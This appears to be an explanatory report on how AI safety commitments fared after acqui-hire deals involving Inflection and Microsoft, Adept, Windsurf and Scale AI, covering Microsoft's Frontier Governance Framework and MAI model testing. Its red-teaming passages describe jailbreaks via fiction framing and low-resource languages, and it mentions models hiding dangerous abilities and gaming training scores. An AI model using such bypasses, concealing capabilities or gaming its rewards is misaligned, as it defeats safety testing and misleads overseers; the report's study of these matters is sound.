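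## Which safety rules covered the team once it was at Microsoft?

The former Inflection team came under Microsoft's safety rules, some of which apply to every AI system the company builds. The most demanding set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, applies to Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman runs. But it covers only very powerful models, which probably excludes MAI-1-preview (2025) and MAI-Thinking-1 (2026), two of the division's main language models. Microsoft does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of MAI-1-preview. It published a detailed evaluation of MAI-Thinking-1, but did not include tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

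### From Copilot to Microsoft's own models

Microsoft first put the team to work on consumer AI, chiefly Copilot, which used OpenAI's models. In August 2025, Microsoft AI released its own models, MAI-1-preview and the speech model MAI-Voice-1. Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft’s New AI Models Add More Naturalistic Speech to Copilot*, describes them as Microsoft's first direct competitors to OpenAI's models.

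In November 2025, Microsoft AI adopted "humanist superintelligence" as its aim, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. The phrase means advanced AI that serves people and does not replace them. The division now has a Superintelligence team and published *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) under that team's name.

By October 2026 the division was training models close to the frontier. Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2, a base model, meaning one trained on large amounts of text but without the further training that turns it into a product. Suleyman told employees the same day that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computing to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report.

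Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in November 2026. It is unclear how many of the people who came with him from Inflection still work there.

While Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, OpenAI was responsible for training them and for the first round of safety testing. Once Microsoft AI trained its own models, Microsoft's rules on model development had to cover both.

### The rules already in place in March 2024

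Microsoft's White House commitments and its Responsible AI Standard covered the team from its first day. Microsoft had also answered the British government's 2023 request for safety policies, and its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) addresses the same nine areas as Inflection's policy.

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's set of internal requirements for building and releasing AI. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, submitted under the G7 code that Inflection had also endorsed, Microsoft says its models and systems undergo "relevant evaluation" and that it then adds safeguards until the overall risk reaches "an appropriate level". These requirements cover far more than the White House commitments because they don't exempt models behind the frontier. They also let Microsoft decide which evaluation is relevant and how much risk is appropriate.

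Microsoft rewrote the Standard in 2026. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, calls the change a "fundamental refresh" in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The new version has separate parts for models, platform services and applications (Lagonsin, *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, 2026). Microsoft's report links the rewrite to AI agents, which combine several models and tools to carry out long tasks, so more can go wrong.

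The White House commitments are harder to apply to the MAI models, because the scope clause could refer to the frontier in July 2023 or the frontier when each model is released. Which reading is used made little difference for Inflection but makes a large difference for Microsoft AI.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a test that measures log-perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that GPT-4 scored about 0.91, MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 and OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. MAI-Base-2 is therefore well ahead of the 2023 frontier but behind the 2026 frontier.

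MAI-1-preview and MAI-Thinking-1 probably also surpass the GPT-4 of July 2023. Microsoft's promise to red-team models in detail and publish a safety report on each covered both if the threshold stayed at that level, but neither if it rose with the industry.

### How the Frontier Governance Framework works

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline that Inflection apparently missed. A year later, Microsoft replaced it with the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which made several changes.

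| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that Microsoft was optimizing for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that count as frontier models under laws such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and some heavily fine-tuned models |
| Capabilities tracked | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
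| Repeat of the full assessment | At least every six months | When the model's risks change materially |
| Review of the framework itself | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

The 2025 version's scope resembled the White House scope clause. Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as either a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability or better-than-frontier performance in most of the six abilities it listed. A model that only matched its competitors would qualify only if it had used enough computing. The 2026 version mostly drops this comparison with other companies' models, so a large model can be in scope even if a competitor has a better one.

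For a model in scope, the assessment has four steps:

1. Microsoft screens the model with difficult general tests of reasoning, science and math, long documents, spatial understanding, autonomous planning and software engineering. It does this during pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), afterwards, and again before release.
2. If the model shows frontier capabilities, staff test it directly for the tracked dangers. They have to try to bring out its full abilities, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, because a casual test can miss what a determined attacker would find.
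3. They rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. A high or critical rating requires stronger security and safeguards, followed by another test.
4. The model can go out only if its rating after safeguards is low or medium. If Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.

The ratings are based on descriptions of what a model can do rather than on test scores. On autonomy, for example, a model rates high if it can do several days' worth of general human work unaided, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It rates critical if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor.

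The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, "or their delegates", make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must set out the case that the risk is low or medium, the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and the safeguards allow a secure release. The framework does not name these officers, specify who writes the recommendation, or require a delegate to be independent of the team that built the model.

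The 2026 version has two important gaps. The second step still depends on a model "demonstrating frontier capabilities", but Microsoft removed the definition of that phrase. The two new dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation, have no rating scale yet because Microsoft is still researching how to test for them.

Microsoft's lack of a scale for manipulation matters most for this team, because Matthew Gray's main criticism of Inflection's 2023 policy was that an AI built for emotional closeness might learn to manipulate people. Microsoft now names manipulation as a danger, which Inflection never did, but it has not said how much manipulative ability would stop a release.

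### Whether the framework covers Microsoft AI

Both versions of the framework clearly include Microsoft AI, though neither mentions it by name. The 2025 text refers to models that "teams at Microsoft" are building. The 2026 text says the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", where "first party" means models Microsoft builds itself.

The only complication is that Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), which describes the training data for a coding model, lists the developer as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited. The framework does not define "Microsoft" or mention subsidiaries. Excluding them would be a strained reading, though, because the framework is presented as part of a program for everything Microsoft develops and deploys.

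The former Inflection team is therefore not exempt from the framework. Whether the framework covers one of the team's models depends on how powerful the model is and, since 2026, on whether it meets the legal definition of a frontier model.

### MAI-1-preview

MAI-1-preview, from August 2025, is the first test of these rules. Microsoft AI put the model on LMArena, a site where the public compares models' answers. It was trained on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and ranked about 13th on the site, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils First In-House MAI Models*.

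Based on those figures, the 2025 framework probably did not require an assessment. A model in 13th place had not surpassed the frontier. It also probably used fewer than 10^26 operations in pre-training, since 15,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed (a typical rate) would need more than six months to perform that many. The framework also covered models that Microsoft was "optimizing for frontier capabilities", even if they did not achieve them. Microsoft AI may have been doing that, but only Microsoft could confirm it.

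Microsoft does not appear to have published a model card, a safety evaluation or a framework rating for MAI-1-preview. A model card is a short public document describing what a model does, how well it performs and what its limits are. MAI-1-preview was an early version on trial, which is a partial excuse, but members of the public were already using it.

Microsoft AI had given more information about an earlier, less important release, MAI-DS-R1, a modified version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. According to systems-analysis.ru, the company published safety results for MAI-DS-R1 and a test in which the model answered 99.3% of questions on blocked topics. The division evidently knew how to publish such results before MAI-1-preview came out.

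### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI was much more open about MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model for math, coding and business use. It released the model to selected customers in June 2026, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, and opened a public preview on 12 August. Microsoft AI's long technical paper, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is also dated June, so customers did not have to wait for the safety results.

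The framework probably did not cover this model either. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a number the model uses at a given moment) for each token (a word or piece of a word). MAI-Thinking-1 has about 35 billion active parameters and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before its final training stage, which comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53 covers models above 10^26. To reach the EU's lower threshold, the final training stage, reinforcement learning, would have had to add more than 40% to the operations used in earlier stages. The EU rules may not have applied in June anyway, since the data summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash lists MAI-Thinking-1 as "coming soon to the EU".

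Microsoft AI's own red-teamers and outside annotators still ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios on the model in fifteen rounds, covering 25 kinds of forbidden content. Each scenario lasted five to ten turns, because many attacks work only after the model has refused once. The model was repeatedly vulnerable to requests framed as fiction, particularly for content about self-harm. After the company retrained it on such failures, attacks in the main problem areas succeeded about 22% less often. Mental health attacks succeeded about 20% less often, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards about 44% less often.

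Outside vendors and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is separate from the developers, then ran their own tests. They found that the model reliably refused some harmful requests in English but would answer them in Yoruba, Telugu, Burmese and other languages. Microsoft AI reports that further training closed much, but not all, of this gap.

The results are good by industry standards but leave plenty of room for misuse. The most sophisticated attacks, which adapt to the model's answers, succeeded 26.8% of the time. They succeeded 25.1% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 32.3% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although those models had their companies' extra safety filters switched on.

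Two omissions matter more than these scores. Microsoft AI declared structured dangerous-capability evaluations "out of scope for this release". It did test whether the model refused requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but that test measures how often the safeguards hold and doesn't measure how much the model could help someone who got past them.

The internal red-teaming also left out agentic tool use, in which the model acts through other software. This is an odd gap, because Microsoft AI sells the model partly for autonomous coding. It would also be a problem under the White House commitments if the threshold for which models they cover stayed at GPT-4, because their list of dangers to test for included tool use.

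If the framework did not cover MAI-Thinking-1, neither omission violated it. But the paper's chapters on evaluation and red-teaming do not mention the framework, give a risk rating or explain why none was needed. One sentence stating how much computing the model had used and which rules applied would have settled whether the framework covered it.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* is far less useful than the paper. The undated card refers readers to the paper for safety results. For the acceptable use policy, supported languages and a summary of the training data, it says only that the provider, Microsoft, "has not supplied this information."

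### Later models in 2026

Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) may be the most thorough safety document for an MAI model. It covers a small, specialized model that finds and fixes security flaws in software. Microsoft released the model in July to approved customers only. The AI Red Team tested its ability to write malware, find flaws in critical infrastructure and build complete attacks. An automated system also drew on more than a million conversations to try to break the model's safeguards.

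An independent assessor then tested the model too, and reported no critical-severity findings. The model scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, which tests the ability to write working attacks.

This is close to the direct testing that the framework prescribes for dangerous capabilities. The card uses the framework's term "leading indicators" but does not cite the framework or give a rating. The testing shows that Microsoft AI can run dangerous-capability tests when it considers a model risky enough, so the absence of such tests for MAI-Thinking-1 looks like a choice.

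MAI-Base-2 may be the first MAI model that the framework clearly covers. It has 80 billion active parameters, so its training would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 21 trillion tokens. Its predecessor was trained on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase alone. If Microsoft used a similar amount for MAI-Base-2 and planned to offer it in the EU, it should have screened the model during and after pre-training. The promise to publish a risk rating applies only when Microsoft decides to deploy a model, so Microsoft did not break it by staying silent in October 2026.

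The next test is MAI Code 2, one of seven models that Microsoft AI released on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that it reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A model that good could plausibly reach the framework's high rating for autonomy, which includes doing most coding tasks as well as an expert. No model card for MAI Code 2 had been found by early December, but the model had been out for less than three weeks.

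### Comparison with Inflection's 2023 policy

The table compares five of Inflection's own rules with what Microsoft has promised in writing and what it has done for MAI models.

| Inflection's 2023 policy | Microsoft's written rules | Microsoft's practice with MAI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch veto:** an independent safety team could delay a launch | Weaker: executives or their delegates decide | Not found |
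| **Outside red-teaming:** required before any public launch | Weaker: used where the model's risks justify it | Matched for MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
| **Bug bounty:** a closed pilot, with a public program to follow | Not found for MAI models | Weaker: a channel for reporting flaws, with no stated reward |
| **Documentation:** safety documents with each new model | Weaker: promised only for models under the framework | Matched for several 2026 models, not found for MAI-1-preview |
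| **Monitoring:** round the clock, with automatic alerts | Matched in kind: monitoring for abuse and a process for incidents | Matched in kind for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |

The launch veto is the clearest loss. At Microsoft, safety staff can test a model and report what they find, but no published rule lets them stop a release on their own. Microsoft's executives may listen to them, and a senior executive is harder to overrule than a small team at a start-up whose chief executive wants to launch. But the executives who can stop a release are also responsible for the company's business.

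The bug bounty row may be too harsh on Microsoft, because the company has long paid researchers who report flaws in its products, including Copilot. It is unclear from the MAI documents whether those programs cover the models themselves.

Microsoft AI now publishes more documentation than its written rules require. Its *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day the model was released, and its *MAI Image 2 Model Card* reports testing by the AI Red Team. But a commitment to publish would still have some value, because Microsoft can stop publishing cards for smaller models without breaking its framework.

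Microsoft is clearly stronger on capability thresholds, which the table leaves out. Its framework describes the level of capability at which a model needs more safeguards, and promises a pause if those safeguards fail. Inflection's policy named no such level.

### Suleyman's statements and outside scrutiny

Suleyman has continued to warn about advanced AI while building it. In November 2026 he said that AI systems improving other AI systems made him "really, really nervous" (Abhijith, 2026, *Really, really nervous*). Abhijith contrasts this warning with Microsoft's race to build frontier AI and its plans to put AI agents on Windows computers.

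Microsoft's rules also address the risk in the warning, since a model that can automate AI research is rated critical for autonomy. This rule would be more meaningful if Microsoft AI published its own models' ratings.

His claims about MAI-Base-2 call for some caution. In October he told employees that it was better than OpenAI's comparable model. In November, once there was a published score that others could compare, he said only that it was "in the same ballpark". Publishing the score was still a step towards openness. OpenAI had asked companies to report this measure so that they could agree on limits to how capable their models become, and Faisal describes Microsoft as the first to respond.

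Microsoft AI also says its models must remain "subordinate technologies under human control" but must not refuse legitimate requests "under the guise of safety and compliance". In training MAI-Thinking-1, the company penalized both harmful answers and needless refusals. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), on a code of conduct for all MAI models.

Outside reviewers have mostly examined the framework's text. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers Microsoft and eleven other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR looks for elements such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment and conditions for halting a release. Microsoft's framework has all four in some form, but it sets thresholds for only three of its five tracked capabilities, and Microsoft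 admits that security for critical-risk models needs more work. METR describes the policies but does not check whether companies follow them.

Government testers may come closer to doing that. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft will work with the UK's AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. They will also study how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts, a topic close to the research on personal AI that Inflection had planned to publish in early 2024.

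## What happened to safety promises in the Adept, Windsurf and Scale AI deals?

Scale AI was the only one of the three start-ups that had made the White House commitments, and it kept nearly all of its staff when Meta hired its chief executive in June 2025. Adept and Windsurf had never made them, so the people who left for Amazon and Google moved to companies that had. None of the three deals repeated what happened at Inflection, where the commitments stayed with a company that had lost almost everyone who worked on them. Scale came closest, because Meta later hired at least six of its researchers for safety work and Scale absorbed its safety lab into a research group with a much broader scope.

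### Adept and Amazon

Adept was a San Francisco start-up that built AI agents for office work, such as extracting information from documents, sending emails and processing applications. David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2022. It had raised more than $410 million and was worth over $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024).

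On 28 June 2024, three months after the Inflection deal, Adept announced that Luan and several colleagues were leaving for Amazon. GeekWire published the memo in which Rohit Prasad, the head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) team, welcomed Luan, four other co-founders and "a few other deeply talented team members".

"A few" seems to understate how many Adept employees joined Amazon. *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, puts the share at two thirds, and Amazon told GeekWire that only about 20 people would remain at Adept. If both figures are right, Adept had around 60 employees, well below the 100 or so that LinkedIn showed.

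Amazon's non-exclusive license covered Adept's agent technology, its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and a few datasets. Amazon and Adept did not disclose the price.

Adept kept its name, its models and a small product team. Its head of engineering, Zach Brock, became chief executive. The company said that building both general intelligence and a business product would have meant spending much of its time raising money for foundation models. Inflection also gave up the most expensive part of its work after its deal.

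Wang and colleagues' list of 16 White House signatories includes Amazon but not Adept. A month before the deal, Amazon had also made the Seoul commitments and joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. The Adept staff who moved to Amazon therefore came under more public commitments there.

The White House commitments probably required very little of the agents that Adept's former staff went on to build at Amazon, though. Amazon signed in July 2023, and its model-specific promises cover only models more powerful than anything else in the industry. At the time of the Adept deal, GeekWire described Amazon as trying to counter the perception that it had fallen behind in AI. A company in that position was unlikely to release such a model.

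The scope test also suits agents badly. Because an agent can click, type and send things, it can do damage even with a model well behind the frontier, for example by emailing a customer's confidential files to the wrong person. But the promise to test for dangers from tool use covers only in-scope models.

The detailed testing promise applied to major public releases of new models, so Amazon did not trigger it by licensing Adept's existing models. Only the general promises applied to the new team from its first day.

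Amazon's record on the White House commitments was mixed. Wang and colleagues gave it 66.7% overall for what it had documented by the end of 2024, six months after the Adept staff arrived. That was nearly twice Inflection's score, but Amazon got no credit for empowering its trust and safety teams. When FedScoop asked Amazon that November whether it would keep the commitments, Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at its cloud division, said the company was committed to "continued collaboration with policymakers" and to putting safeguards in place, but did not explicitly say it would keep them.

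At Amazon, Luan led a team called AGI Autonomy and took over an existing automation group. In December 2024, Amazon put him and Pieter Abbeel, a co-founder of the robotics start-up Covariant, in charge of a new lab for agents and AGI. Amazon cut jobs in its AGI team in July 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Layoffs Continue* (2026). It is unclear how many former Adept employees were still there or whether the cuts affected them.

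### Windsurf, Google and Cognition

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, makes an AI coding tool. In July 2025 it split into parts that came under different safety rules.

According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, an article in The Batch, Bloomberg reported in early May that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The deal fell through partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property through its relationship with OpenAI. On 11 July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of his colleagues. Three days later Cognition, the start-up behind the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of the company.

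Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion. ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* reports that this covers both license fees and pay for the people Google hired. The $650 million reported for Inflection leaves out pay, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Google took no stake in Windsurf, and Cognition did not disclose what it paid for the company.

Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some research staff joined Google DeepMind to work on coding agents for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Most of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed, according to Board Stewardship's *Windsurf Co-Founders Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen & Team To Join Google DeepMind*. Jeff Wang, the head of business, became chief executive.

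The people who went to Google came under its White House commitments, which date from July 2023 and have the same scope clause as Amazon's. The clause matters less at Google because Gemini models compete with the most powerful models available, and some could plausibly surpass them all at release. For any that do, Google has committed to the detailed testing and the public report.

Google also had the better record, which Wang and colleagues scored at 80%. They credited both Google and Inflection with empowering their trust and safety teams, in Google's case partly because trust and safety reviews were part of its process before launching a model. If Google still did these reviews in July 2025, the Windsurf recruits joined a company with a safeguard very similar to the one Inflection lost.

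The licensed technology is harder to trace. VentureBeat, citing CNBC, describes a non-exclusive license to "select Windsurf technology". Windsurf had built its own coding models, and it is unclear whether the license includes them. Even if it does, the commitments might not cover those models. The July wording requires a model to be more powerful "overall", and a specialized coding model could be the best in the world at programming without meeting that requirement.

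Cognition bought the company itself, including its intellectual property, product, brand and business operations. Windsurf's coding models would have gone with the intellectual property, subject to Google's right to use whatever it had licensed. Neither company was one of the 16 signatories, so the White House commitments did not apply to the product, the models or most of the staff before or after the sale.

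Windsurf is a partial exception because its tool also gave programmers access to other companies' models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and its promises about a model apply whichever product a customer uses to reach it. They do not cover what Windsurf builds around the model, such as how much the tool may change in a customer's code without asking.

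If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, the whole company would have belonged to a signatory. Instead, a small group of employees went to Google, also a signatory, and the rest of the company went to Cognition, which had signed no such commitments. The split resulted from a dispute over Microsoft's access to Windsurf's intellectual property and from Google's interest in a few particular people. Nobody seems to have chosen it for safety reasons.

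### How the Scale AI deal differed

Scale AI prepares data that other companies use to train their models, and tests those models. By 13 June 2025 Meta had finalized a deal to pay around $15 billion in cash for 49% of Scale, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Later reports put the price at $14.3 billion. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence effort, and Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to go with Wang.

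Fortune (2025) grouped Meta's Scale AI deal with the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, as examples of what had become a standard way for large companies to get AI expertise from start-ups. The comparison helps explain Meta's motives but is less useful for understanding safety promises, because Meta bought shares in Scale AI, while Microsoft bought a license from Inflection.

Once a larger company has licensed a start-up's technology and hired its people, it can do without the start-up. A stake does not by itself give any right to use the technology, but it loses value if the start-up fails. Meta's stake in Scale was worth billions of dollars, so Meta had a strong reason to want Scale to keep operating with enough staff to do its work. Amazon had no comparable reason to care what became of Adept.

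Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, so Meta could not use them to make Scale keep or drop its safety promises. Meta did have an informal connection to Scale, because Wang, a senior Meta employee, stayed on Scale's board, according to Fortune (2025). Reid Hoffman similarly sat on the boards of both Microsoft and Inflection.

Droege sought to distinguish Scale's deal from the earlier ones in a memo to customers, employees and investors on 18 June. "Unlike some other recent tech deals", he wrote, this was "not a pivot or a winding down". Newsio (2025), reporting on the memo, also quotes his claim that Scale remained "unequivocally, an independent company".

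He was right that Scale was not winding down, but in July 2025 it laid off 200 full-time employees, or 14% of its staff, according to Benzinga's *Scale AI Slashes 14% Of Workforce After Meta's $14 Billion Investment*. Droege told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. Scale probably lost many more people to these cuts than to Meta's hiring.

### What Scale had promised

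Scale made the White House commitments on 12 September 2023, in the second group of companies. Scale AI's *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) quotes Alexandr Wang calling it "imperative for the tech industry to take proactive measures like these". The company called red-teaming a core pillar of its approach. The White House had chosen Scale to build the platform for a large public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, that summer.

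Scale had promised more than Inflection or Meta in one respect, because under the September scope clause, whether a model is covered depends on how it compares with the company's own earlier models.

However, Scale made very few models. Fortune wrote in June 2025 that it "doesn't make AI models". That was slightly too strong, because FedScoop had reported seven months earlier that Scale had just released a language model for military use. The September wording doesn't address companies that have no earlier model to compare with. On a natural reading, it covered the military model if Scale had made nothing better before, and Scale then owed a public report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations.

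Wang and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch a flaw in the commitments. The White House asked companies with very different businesses to make the same promises. For example, it asked companies that mostly do not develop models to promise stronger security for model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for a particular company or role in the AI industry.

Scale scored 36.7%, the same as Inflection. It got zero for securing model weights and full marks for watermarking, but neither result is very informative because Scale mainly works on other companies' models.

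In November 2024, seven months before the Meta deal, Scale told FedScoop that it intended to follow through on the commitments. FedScoop reported no answer from Meta.

Scale does not appear to have withdrawn its commitments since then. Like Inflection's, they belong to the company, which still has most of its staff. The people who left for Meta moved from a company that had signed the September wording to one that had signed the looser July wording.

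### Scale's safety lab after the deal

The commitments mostly cover a company's own models, but Scale did its most useful safety work on other companies' models. Much of that work came from the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which Scale launched in 2023 to work with standards bodies on benchmarks for language models, along with better red-teaming methods. This work fits well with two of the White House commitments that have no scope limit, those on safety research and on sharing information about risks. What happened to SEAL is therefore the best available guide to whether Scale followed through.

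In August 2025, Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* reported that Meta had hired heavily from Scale for safety and evaluations, including at least six researchers. It is unclear what share of SEAL these hires made up, and some may have worked elsewhere in Scale.

Scale AI's lab carried on without them. The *PropensityBench* page on its website, from late 2025, shows three public leaderboards under the heading of safety. PropensityBench tests what a model would do if it had dangerous tools alongside safe ones. Most safety tests measure only what a model can do, but a model may hide a dangerous ability or be inclined to misuse one it rarely shows.

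In March 2026 Scale made SEAL part of a new research hub, Scale Labs. In *Introducing Scale Labs*, Liu (2026) described the hub as "extending SEAL's work" into agents, training methods, business use and helping governments adopt AI. One of its five main areas is oversight of AI risks, including adversarial stress tests, and Scale was extending FORTRESS, one of its safety benchmarks, for government use. But the lab's name no longer included the word "safety", and most of the new subjects were commercial.

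The papers since then are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Of three papers that Scale Labs listed for January and February 2026, two were labeled "Safety". By September, none of the six newest papers on its front page had that label, and three were about AI for business customers.

However, the labels don't reliably show which work concerns safety. One of the two "Safety" papers from early 2026 was about how agents handle unclear instructions in long tasks. Two of the September items without the label matter for safety in the ordinary sense of the word. One was a medical benchmark on which every system tested committed to an answer more often than the evidence justified, and the other was a method for stopping models from gaming the scores used to train them.

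Scale was also still hiring for this work in 2026. Its job advertisement *Strategic Projects Lead, Red Team* describes a "Red Team and Safety function" that attacks leading models on behalf of their developers and publishes benchmarks. The advertisement calls the team "nimble", so it is probably small.

The Meta deal created a different problem for the lab because it gave people a reason to distrust its results. SEAL ranks models from competing companies, and one of those companies now owned almost half of Scale. Meta had no votes, but a poor result for its models would embarrass Scale's largest investor. There is no evidence that Meta ever influenced a ranking, and not all of its competitors stopped using Scale's tests. According to Liu, OpenAI was recommending Scale's SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, nine months after the deal.

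The direction of Scale's business is a more serious threat to the lab. In July 2026 the company named Francis deSouza, former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interprets the choice as a shift from data work to selling AI applications to businesses, which Scale expected to become the larger part of the company within 18 months. Inflection's safety publications ended after its new management made a similar shift in 2024.

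In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that prepares data for leading AI labs, including OpenAI and Google. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Scale was still investing in that business. As far as is known, the cuts did not include the safety team, but that team sells its services to the same labs and would have fewer customers if Scale moved away from those labs.

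Scale has at least partly kept its general promise to do safety research. It still publishes tests that other companies use, which is much more than Inflection could show a year after its own deal. It is harder to tell whether Scale kept its model-specific promises, because it is unclear how many models they covered.

### The deals side by side

The table also includes Nvidia's deals with the chip start-up Groq and the model developer Poolside, Google's deal with Character.AI, and Meta's June 2026 hiring of a team from the AI security start-up Virtue AI. Dates in the third and fourth columns show when a company made the White House commitments.

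| Deal | What the larger company got | Start-up signed | Larger company signed | Effect on the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | Almost all staff and a license | July 2023 | July 2023 | They stayed with a company that had lost its team |
| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | About two thirds of staff and a license | No | July 2023 | Staff who moved came under Amazon's |
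| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | Both founders, several key staff and a license | No | July 2023 | Staff who moved came under Google's |
| Scale AI and Meta, June 2025 | A 49% non-voting stake, the chief executive and a few staff | September 2023 | July 2023 | They stayed with a company that kept most of its team |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | The chief executive, some researchers and a license | No | July 2023 | Staff who moved came under Google's; the rest joined Cognition, which had none |
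| Groq and Nvidia, December 2025 | Two top executives and a license | No | September 2023 | Staff who moved came under Nvidia's |
| Virtue AI and Meta, June 2026 | Three founders and other staff | No | July 2023 | Staff who moved came under Meta's for about four months |
| Poolside and Nvidia, reported August 2026 | A planned license, a stake and more than 100 staff | No | September 2023 | Staff who move would come under Nvidia's |

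Inflection is the only signatory in the table that lost nearly its whole team. Most signatories are far too big for another company to hire almost everyone, so the risk is mainly to the smaller ones. Scale avoided it because Meta wanted its chief executive much more than the rest of its workforce.

In the other six deals, people left a company with no White House commitments for one that had them. That may be an improvement for those people, but their old products did not move with them. Adept kept its agents, Character.AI kept its chatbots and Cognition got Windsurf's coding tool. Customers of all three went on using products that the commitments did not cover, and many of the people who understood those products best had left.

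A signatory's promises also don't always fit the work of the people it hires. The commitments cover generative AI models, but Groq designs chips, so a promise to red-team new models doesn't apply to its work. Nvidia's deal with Poolside would be more relevant because Poolside's staff build models and Nvidia signed the broader September version of the commitments.

The benefit can also be brief, as with Virtue AI. Meta's Superintelligence Labs hired its founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo and part of their team to improve the security of Meta's AI agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). That April, Meta had written in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* that security and user protections were "more important than ever".

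By 2 October, Meta was letting the Virtue AI hires go, about four months after taking on the start-up's founders. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company attributed this to clashing work styles and said its AI division remained focused on safety. Virtue AI, which tested models for several developers, had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards agency before June.

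No team in the table moved from a signatory to a company that had signed nothing, which would be the worst case for the commitments, but it could easily have happened. FedScoop points out that Elon Musk's AI company xAI was never publicly identified as a signatory. If xAI had hired Inflection's staff in March 2024 on the terms Microsoft did, they would have gone on building consumer AI with none of the eight commitments covering their work.

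## What wording would have made the promises follow the people and the models?

The most effective wording would have required every signatory to take on the published safety promises of any other signatory whose models or technical staff it acquired. Microsoft had also made the White House commitments, so this clause in the shared text would have bound it in March 2024 without any further agreement. Inflection could not have achieved this alone, because its own promises could not bind a company that hired its staff.

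A requirement to report the loss of a safety team would have been much easier to agree on. It would not have bound Microsoft, but the public would have learned within weeks that almost everyone behind Inflection's promises had left.

The table compares five possible devices by whether each would have preserved the promises Inflection made in its own name, since Microsoft had already made the eight shared ones.

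| Device | What it would have covered in March 2024 | What would have escaped |
|---|---|---|
| A clause binding whoever receives a signatory's models or most of its technical staff | Inflection-2.5 and the former Inflection team's work at Microsoft | The same deal with a company that had not signed |
| A safety condition in the technology license | Microsoft's use of Inflection's models and protected know-how | Work that relied only on the team's general skills |
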